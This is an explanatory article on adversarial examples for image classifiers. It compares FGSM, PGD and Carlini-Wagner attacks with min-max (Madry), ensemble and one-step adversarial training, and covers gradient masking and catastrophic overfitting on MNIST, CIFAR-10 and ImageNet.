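# Min-max adversarial training (the Madry defence) and ensemble adversarial training: how much robustness each gives against different attacks

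## Adversarial examples and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person, but the model assigns it to a different class, often with high confidence. Adversarial examples matter for security, because people have incentives to fool content filters and malware detectors, and for anyone who wants to know a model's worst-case behaviour, which random testing rarely reveals.

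Adversarial training, the best-known family of defences, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Two versions appeared within weeks of each other in 2017. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced min-max training, often called the Madry defence, which trains a network on the most damaging changes that an attack can find against that same network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of that name, which adds changes computed on other, fixed networks. Both groups reported large gains against the attacks they tried. Determining whether such gains hold against other attacks is harder and requires some care about what an attack measures.

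### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ. Its input x is a list of pixel values, scaled here to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes one score per class, and these scores are called logits, Z(x). The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can be read as probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the classifier's output is when the true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to y. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0.

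Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input x, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. An entry is positive if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses ∇ₓL to change x so that the loss rises.

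### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a suitable weight. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused a misclassification. They altered a set of unrelated pictures so that AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich".

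Random changes to an image do far less harm than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but the classifier still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made for one network often fool another. Changes computed on one small digit classifier caused 20.3% errors on a second classifier with narrower layers, which made no errors under somewhat larger random noise. Shared training data did not explain this. When they split 60,000 training images into halves and trained a separate network on each, changes made for one network caused 5.9% errors on the other, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. This effect was weak, but scaling the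 changes up by about two thirds raised the error rate to 43%, while noise still caused only 2.7%. How well an attack transfers therefore depends a good deal on the size of the change it may make.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to an image can fool neural networks because the networks behave linearly enough to share a weakness of linear models. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on images changed this way with ε = 0.25.

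### How large is a "small" change?

Three measures of size recur throughout this literature. For a change δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ:

- the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|;
- the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
- the L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

A test fixes a norm and a budget ε, and the perturbation set consists of all changes whose norm is at most ε. Researchers don't think these norms match human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* while using them. Researchers still use these norms mostly because they make claims precise enough to refute.

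The meaning of a budget also depends on the images. Nearly all the numbers come from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes and is by far the hardest of the three.

An L∞ budget of ε also limits the L2 and L1 norms of a change. If all n values move by the full ε, the L2 norm is ε√n and the L1 norm is εn. An MNIST digit has 784 values, so the usual MNIST budget of ε = 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 and an L1 change of up to 0.3 × 784 ≈ 235. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55.4, and its usual budget is 8/255 (eight brightness levels out of 255, which some papers write as 8). The ImageNet row below uses the budget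 of Tramèr and colleagues and 299 × 299 pixel images.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Values per image | Largest L2 change | Largest L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet, 16/256 ≈ 0.063 | 268,203 | 32.4 | 16,763 |

The perturbation budget for MNIST can be ten times that for CIFAR-10 because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a digit stays readable when every pixel shifts by a quarter of the brightness range.

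On MNIST, an L∞ budget of 0.3 and an L2 budget of 1.5 each allow changes that the other forbids. An attacker with the L2 budget can flip two pixels from black to white, for a norm of √2 ≈ 1.41, which the L∞ budget forbids. An attacker with the L∞ budget can change all 784 pixels by 0.3, for an L2 norm of 8.4, which the L2 budget forbids. The table therefore does not show that the L∞ budget covers every L2 change up to 8.4, and robustness in one norm does not by definition bring robustness in another.

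### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the most damaging change in the L∞ set when the loss is a linear function of the input, and also for logistic regression. On a neural network, FGSM takes little compute and is often enough to cause a misclassification. At ε = 0.25, it raised one MNIST network's error rate to 89.4%.

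Real losses curve, however, so the best direction at x may be a poor one a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is a small step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point in it. For L∞, that means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the set, and on MNIST they take 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. The steps total 0.4, which is more than the budget, so the attack has room to change direction. PGD is stronger than FGSM in that it generally finds a higher loss under the same budget.

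Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) returns to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, and looks for the smallest change that causes the error. In its L2 form, with t the wrong class that the attacker wants, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

With κ at 0, the term f is positive while some other class outscores t, and zero once t leads. A larger κ requires a more confident error. If the constant c is too small, the attack stays too near the original image to succeed, and if c is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search over c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018), running the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures took over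 35 hours, which makes it too slow for routine use in training.

Using logits in f matters because it avoids a problem that made earlier attacks fail against defensive distillation. This defence, which retrains a network on another network's softened outputs, had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on every image. Distillation had made the logits nearly a hundred times larger, which pushed the softmax output so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient was rounded to zero in computer arithmetic. Attacks on the cross-entropy loss therefore had no gradient to follow. This was an early case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

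C&W is somewhat better than PGD at finding small changes, but taking many steps instead of one strengthens an attack much more. Carlini and Wagner compared L∞ attacks on an ordinary MNIST network, each aiming at a randomly chosen wrong class. FGSM reached the chosen class for only 42% of images, with an average change of 0.26 when it succeeded. An iterated FGSM, which is similar to PGD, always succeeded, with an average change of 0.19, and C&W always succeeded with 0.16. On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller, with averages of 0.014 for iterated FGSM and 0.013 for C&W. Under a fixed L∞ budget, C&W's advantage can disappear. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD with the C&W loss left 46.8% of images correctly classified, and PGD with the ordinary loss left 45.8%.

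### What the attacker knows

All three formulas need the model's gradients, so they assume a white-box attacker. Tramèr and colleagues give this attacker access to the parameters, the training data, the training procedure and the random numbers used in training. Their transfer attacker knows the training procedure and the architecture but not the parameters or the random numbers, and never queries the target. This attacker trains a substitute model and runs a white-box attack on it, in the hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. An attacker who can send inputs to the target and observe its answers falls between these two.

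Attacks are usually much less effective when transferred from another model. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used a one-step attack similar to FGSM against Inception v3, a standard classifier. The error rate was 69.6% when they computed the attack on Inception v3 itself and 43.8% when they computed it on the related Inception v4. Iterated attacks cause more errors than one-step attacks on the model they target but transfer at lower rates, so the best white-box attack is not always the best one to transfer.

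A white-box attacker can also use transfer attacks, so is never weaker than an attacker limited to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends checking that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box ones. If they succeed more often, the white-box attack is not working properly, probably because of gradient masking, and its low success rate is very weak evidence that the model is robust.

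### Two ways of scoring a defence

The more common score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The figure means little unless those conditions are reported with it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a complete claim, which is 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. The other score is the minimum perturbation, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a given image, which researchers report as a mean or median over many images.

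Let d(x) be the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies the unaltered image. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, and plotting it against ε shows the model's robustness at every budget. Two models' curves can cross, so which model looks better can depend on the budget chosen. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, scored CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, and found that changing the L2 budget from its usual value moved 17 of them by at least five places in the ranking.

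Robust accuracy and minimum perturbation, when measured by an attack, are both upper bounds on the true values. An attack can find a damaging change, but if it fails, one may still exist. Establishing true robust accuracy would require showing that no change in the perturbation set causes an error, which is computationally intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is.

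The flattery can be gross. Rony and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with no defence at all, under an L2 budget of 0.5. Judged by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear, it kept 38.3% accuracy. Judged by C&W, it kept 0.2%. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.7, although anyone who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Their own CIFAR-10 network, at 8/255, shows how far one model's score can move:

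| Attack on the same min-max-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a separately min-max-trained copy | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The lowest figure is the closest to the truth, and a better attack could still lower it.

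An attack's success rate can make a model look less robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful whenever it produces the wrong label, "no matter how much change was required". With no limit on the size of the change, every useful classifier must fail, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A success rate of 100% therefore doesn't measure how robust a model is, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise reporting the size of the change instead when an attack has no limit. Rony and colleagues found that the C&W attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against both an undefended network and the min-max-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But the average L2 change it needed was 0.134 for the undefended network and 0.691 for the trained one, and accuracy when the change was limited to 0.5 was 0.2% and 57.1% respectively. The two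 networks differ a little in architecture, which hardly explains a fivefold difference in the change needed.

Those distances are still upper bounds, so min-max training might only have made C&W worse at finding small perturbations. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ruled this out in one small case. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, once ordinarily and once by min-max training, and used a formal verification program to find the true minimum L∞ perturbation to within 0.001. C&W's perturbations were about 12% larger than the minimum on average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best C&W found. The excess was about the same for both networks, so the comparison between them was still valid. On the 35 pairs of image and target label for which the program finished on both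 networks, min-max training raised the average true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, compared with 4.3 when measured by C&W alone. Proof methods of the time could handle only a few hundred neurons, so researchers had to rely on attacks to test networks of practical size.

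## Training on one-step attacks: its failure in 2017 and its repair from 2020

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every training step, because old examples become less effective as the network's parameters change. The search that Szegedy and colleagues had used was too slow for this. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so the first practical adversarial training, called one-step training, used examples from FGSM or close variants, made with a single gradient step on the network being trained. It worked very well against one-step attacks but hardly at all against stronger ones, and researchers took several years to work out why.

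### First results on MNIST and ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

On MNIST, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut a large network's error rate on unaltered digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. The gain on FGSM examples depended on the direction of the pixel changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits whose pixels they had moved up or down by ε at random, the error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2%.

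In their results, the trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were computed on the trained network itself. When transferred examples cause more errors than direct ones, it is a sign of gradient masking. The gap was small, but Tramèr and colleagues later cited it as an early hint of the problem.

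Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet. They trained the classifier Inception v3 on batches of 32 photographs, half of which they replaced with adversarial versions. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. For most experiments they replaced FGSM with a variant called Step-LL, which uses the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

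x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign means the step lowers the loss for y_LL, pushing the picture toward that class. At a budget of 16 levels, an ordinary Inception v3 classified 29.5% of Step-LL images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 73.9%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training on any one of the one-step methods also gave some protection against the others.

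Attacks that took more steps removed nearly all of this robustness. Against an iterated version of Step-LL at the same budget, the adversarially trained network scored 1.5% and the ordinary one 0.7%. Against iterated FGSM, the adversarially trained network scored 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, but this took a lot of computation and they saw no benefit.

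The researchers found some reassurance in how poorly iterated attacks transferred between models. Of the iterated Step-LL examples that fooled one Inception v3, only 13% fooled a second copy, compared with 56% for FGSM. An attacker who could not inspect the target therefore seemed limited to one-step attacks, which the adversarially trained network resisted.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on attacked photographs (87.0%) than on unaltered ones (76.6%), an effect they called label leaking. FGSM computes its change from the true label in a simple, predictable way, so the change carries information about the label that a network can learn to use. The effect disappeared in their experiments with iterated attacks or attacks that did not use the true label. They advised against testing with FGSM and suggested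 computing the change from the network's predicted label instead.

They then re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it also leaked labels, though for at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits. The effect had gone unnoticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

Access to the true label may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never used the true label, and explains it instead by the correlation between gradients at clean and adversarial images. This correlation became slightly negative for some small budgets. On this account, a step along the clean image's gradient could lower the loss even if the network had not learned to decode a hidden label.

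### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues gave a general account of how this can happen. The goal of adversarial training is a low loss at the worst point in the perturbation set, but one-step training only lowers the loss at the point that FGSM picks. The parameters determine how the network classifies that point, and they also determine which point FGSM picks. There are therefore two very different ways to reach a low training loss. Write θ* for the trained parameters, x_FGSM for the attacked image, and let the maximum run over all changes δ in the perturbation set. In the first case,

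L(θ*, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ*, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

FGSM finds a change about as bad as any, and even that change does no harm, so the network is robust. In the second case,

L(θ*, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ*, x + δ, y)

Training on FGSM examples can lead to what Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, where FGSM finds a harmless change to the input even though much more harmful ones exist. The training loss can be as low there as it is for a robust model, because it is computed on the change FGSM finds and not on the worst one.

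Suppose the loss rises steadily as one pixel gets brighter, except for a small ripple around the pixel's present value, where the loss briefly falls. FGSM follows the gradient there, so it darkens the pixel by the full ε and lands where the loss is low, although brightening it by ε would have caused an error. A network with ripples like this around its training images has a low loss on FGSM examples but is not robust.

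Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that gradient descent on this objective cannot account for how the attack will respond to a change in the parameters, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. The gradient therefore does not steer the network towards parameters that make the next FGSM step harmless. But a parameter change that happens to have this effect lowers the loss, and nothing in the objective then favours reversing it.

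To look for the degenerate minimum, Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss that the one-step attack Step-LL reached as a share of the loss that an iterated attack reached. The share was 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one from Kurakin and colleagues. A lower share means a weaker one-step attack, although the paper's wording, "within 19%" of the optimum, could be misread as a shortfall of only 19%. The shares of the maximum loss may be lower still, since the iterated attack may not reach that maximum.

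Cross-entropy keeps growing after an image is misclassified, so a ratio of 19% on an undefended network doesn't necessarily mean the attack was poor. The drop in the ratio is more informative than its level. The drop was starker on MNIST, where the ratio fell from 17% and 25% to 0% for two of the network designs.

Two other measurements fit the diagnosis. The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterated changes (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02, and the average gradient size rose from 0.10 to 0.17. So the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions rather than vanishing as they had under defensive distillation.

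Overfitting to Step-LL images does not fully explain these results. Tramèr and colleagues found that training also weakened the Step-LL examples generated from the network. Examples from an ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% errors on an undefended Inception v4, but examples from the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. Inception v4 had never seen an adversarial example in training, so the drop must have come from weaker examples.

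### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading region around an image is small, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack called R+FGSM on this idea. It splits the budget ε into a random part α and a remainder:

1. Move every pixel up or down by α, choosing the direction at random. Call the result x′.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′.
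3. Move every pixel by a further ε − α in the direction that raises the loss at x′.

The two moves add up to at most ε, so the result stays within the budget. With α = ε/2, the value used on ImageNet, half of the budget goes to noise and each pixel changes by −ε, 0 or +ε. Like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient. R+Step-LL replaces the FGSM step with Step-LL.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. A higher error rate means a more successful attack. Inception ResNet v2 is a second, larger classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way.

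| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step-trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, one-step-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| R+Step-LL, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two-step iterated attack, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

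On the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, a white-box one-step attack caused 26.6% errors, while one transferred from an undefended network caused 36.3%, the reverse of the usual order. This also weakens the reassurance that Kurakin and colleagues had drawn from transfer rates, because an attacker could use the more effective attack without seeing the trained network.

The random step raised the error rate on the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% reached by a two-step iterated attack. The two attacks differ mainly in their first step, so on this network a random first step worked better than one that followed the local gradient. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack was stronger. The random step also helped against the ordinary networks, which suggests that some roughness in the loss near the data is normal and that one-step training makes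 it much worse.

Tramèr and colleagues next trained a network on MNIST against R+FGSM, a one-step attack strengthened by a random step. After 100 passes through the training data (epochs), the network classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. They turned instead to examples computed on other, fixed networks, so that the network in training could not influence the examples' strength.

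### Complete failure on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, but for comparison they also trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples. They used a simple network and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. The table gives accuracies at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% |
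| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |

The wide FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, another case of label leaking, and lower under PGD than that of the undefended network. Testing it only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have made it look robust to adversarial examples.

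Adding a random first step did not expose the failure here, since accuracy stayed at 95.0%. The irregularities in the loss that misled FGSM on this network apparently extended further from the image than those that the random step had escaped in Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. R+FGSM is therefore a useful attack but an unreliable test, because a defence that withstands it may have no robustness.

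Transferred attacks exposed the weakness of FGSM training. FGSM examples from an ordinary wide network reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, more than 40 points below its accuracy under white-box FGSM. PGD examples from the same kind of source reduced it to 56.5%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary wide network under that attack. FGSM training therefore gave some protection against an attacker who works from an undefended substitute. It gave none against PGD examples from a second FGSM-trained wide network, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An attacker who knows how the target was trained can train such a copy.

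Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure of FGSM training to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can easily overfit. They added that FGSM training can work when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear across the perturbation set that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

### A close variant that works

By 2020 most researchers had written off one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small modification could make it work. Their recipe for each image is:

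1. Draw a starting change δ at random, with each entry spread evenly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and add a step of size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε, and train on x + δ.

The new recipe differs from R+FGSM in only two ways. It can start anywhere in the perturbation set, whereas R+FGSM starts at a corner of a cube half that size. It also takes a gradient step of ε or somewhat more, instead of ε/2, and relies on clipping to stay within the budget.

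Wong and colleagues tested the two changes separately on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten training runs for each version. Training on R+FGSM gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported from a single network was within the normal variation between runs. The larger step alone did not help (26.5%, with a standard deviation of 32 points). The new starting point alone raised the average to 72.9%. Both changes together raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

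After the failure in 2017, a good score from one-step training deserves suspicion. Wong and colleagues therefore did more than test with PGD. They trained small MNIST networks and used formal verification to compute their exact robustness at a budget of 0.1. Proven robust accuracy was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD training. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures, because the proof does not rely on an attack. Verification could not handle a budget of 0.3 or networks trained on larger datasets, so the evidence for those cases still comes from attacks.

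On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. Plain FGSM training gave 0.00% accuracy under this attack. Adding a random start to the training attack raised accuracy to 44.0% with a step of 8/255 and 46.1% with a step of 10/255, but with a step of 16/255 accuracy was again 0.00%.

They concluded that the method was as effective as PGD training, which somewhat overstates their results. Its robust accuracy matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but when they gave PGD training the same modern speed-ups, it reached 50.7%. The method's main advantage is speed. The one-step run took 12 minutes and the PGD run 69 minutes on the same kind of hardware. On ImageNet, one-step training reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, though at a budget of 2/255, an eighth of what Kurakin and colleagues had attempted.

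### Catastrophic overfitting

The scores of 0.00% led Wong and colleagues to look at how robustness develops during training. Under plain FGSM training, the network first becomes moderately robust to PGD. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy against PGD drops to zero while its accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, since overfitting usually means doing well on the training data but poorly on new data, and here the robustness to PGD disappears on the training data too.

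This makes the collapse easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at a time and stopped training when the accuracy suddenly fell. With this check, plain FGSM training kept 38.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.1% because training ended too early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse in a standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had maximised the loss nearly as well as PGD.

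Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the perturbation set around it. If the loss is linear across the set, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst change exactly. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, as the network reached the degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and colleagues. Training had made real progress before then because randomly initialised networks start with well-aligned gradients (0.85 in this case). For a simple one-layer network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment at initialisation is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches.

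They reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four small filters. One of the four had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, so slight random changes to the image altered which units were active and changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

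### Why the random start helps, and where it stops helping

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start worked by making the training examples more varied. FGSM examples change nearly every pixel by exactly ε, and R+FGSM examples change it by ε or not at all, so a network could become robust to changes of those sizes but not to sizes in between. In support, they showed that PGD attacks on a collapsed network tend to find changes of intermediate size.

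Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but pushing each pixel's final change out to ±ε, so that the network trained on no intermediate values. It reached 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Intermediate values are therefore unnecessary, at least when the attack uses several steps to find a corner.

They instead attribute the benefit of the random start to smaller perturbations. A random start followed by clipping reduces the average size of the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the expected L2 length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. So they trained with plain FGSM at 7/255 and got 45.4% robust accuracy at the full budget of 8/255, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Both runs used early stopping. This is strong evidence that the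 randomness itself does little.

It also predicts that the random start will fail at larger budgets, and on CIFAR-10 it does. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start network scored 0%. The usual test budget of 8/255 falls between the 6/255 and 9/255 limits, which makes the method look more dependable than it is.

One-step training with a random start can also collapse if it runs for longer. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs in their main CIFAR-10 runs. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reported that on CIFAR-10 the random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th but did not prevent it.

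### Keeping the gradients aligned

If the collapse is a loss of gradient alignment, a natural remedy is to penalise that loss during training. The method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, GradAlign, adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary FGSM training loss:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change within the perturbation set, E is the average over images and random changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way throughout the set. It depends only on the gradient's direction, so the network cannot reduce it by shrinking the gradients.

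The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets and also at 32/255, where the network is too inaccurate to be useful in practice. Because a penalty on gradients might produce a new kind of gradient masking, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack, which reduced the GradAlign network's accuracy to 44.5% at 8/255 and the random-start network's to 42.8%. The drop from the PGD score was similar for both networks and in line with the usual two or three points. At 16/255 the GradAlign network's accuracy fell further,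 to 20.6%.

Two-step PGD at 16/255 has a low average and a standard deviation of 14 points, so multi-step training can also collapse if the steps are few and the budget is large.

GradAlign loses much of the speed advantage of one-step training. Differentiating a penalty that contains gradients takes a lot of computation, and training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Two-step PGD should take only about one and a half times as long as FGSM, because it needs three gradient computations per batch instead of two, and it scored slightly higher than GradAlign at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The case for GradAlign is stronger at large budgets, where two PGD steps are not enough.

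The ImageNet results are hard to reconcile with these findings. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and it reached 20.6% robust accuracy at 6/255. Adding a random start made training collapse at 6/255 after about three epochs, and robust accuracy ended at 0.1%, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be a fluke of one run, but it is a reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 thresholds apply to other datasets.

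### One-step training in 2026

Researchers still use one-step training when computing time is short, and are still working on the collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes it much as Wong and colleagues did, as a sudden fall to 0% against multi-step attacks while robustness to FGSM rises. It groups the many remedies by mechanism. Some add noise, and some penalise irregular behaviour in the network. Others adjust the size of the attack step, including a 2025 method that sets the step for each image according to how similar the random starting noise is to the gradient's direction. Another group starts the attack from changes saved earlier in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing these methods fairly.

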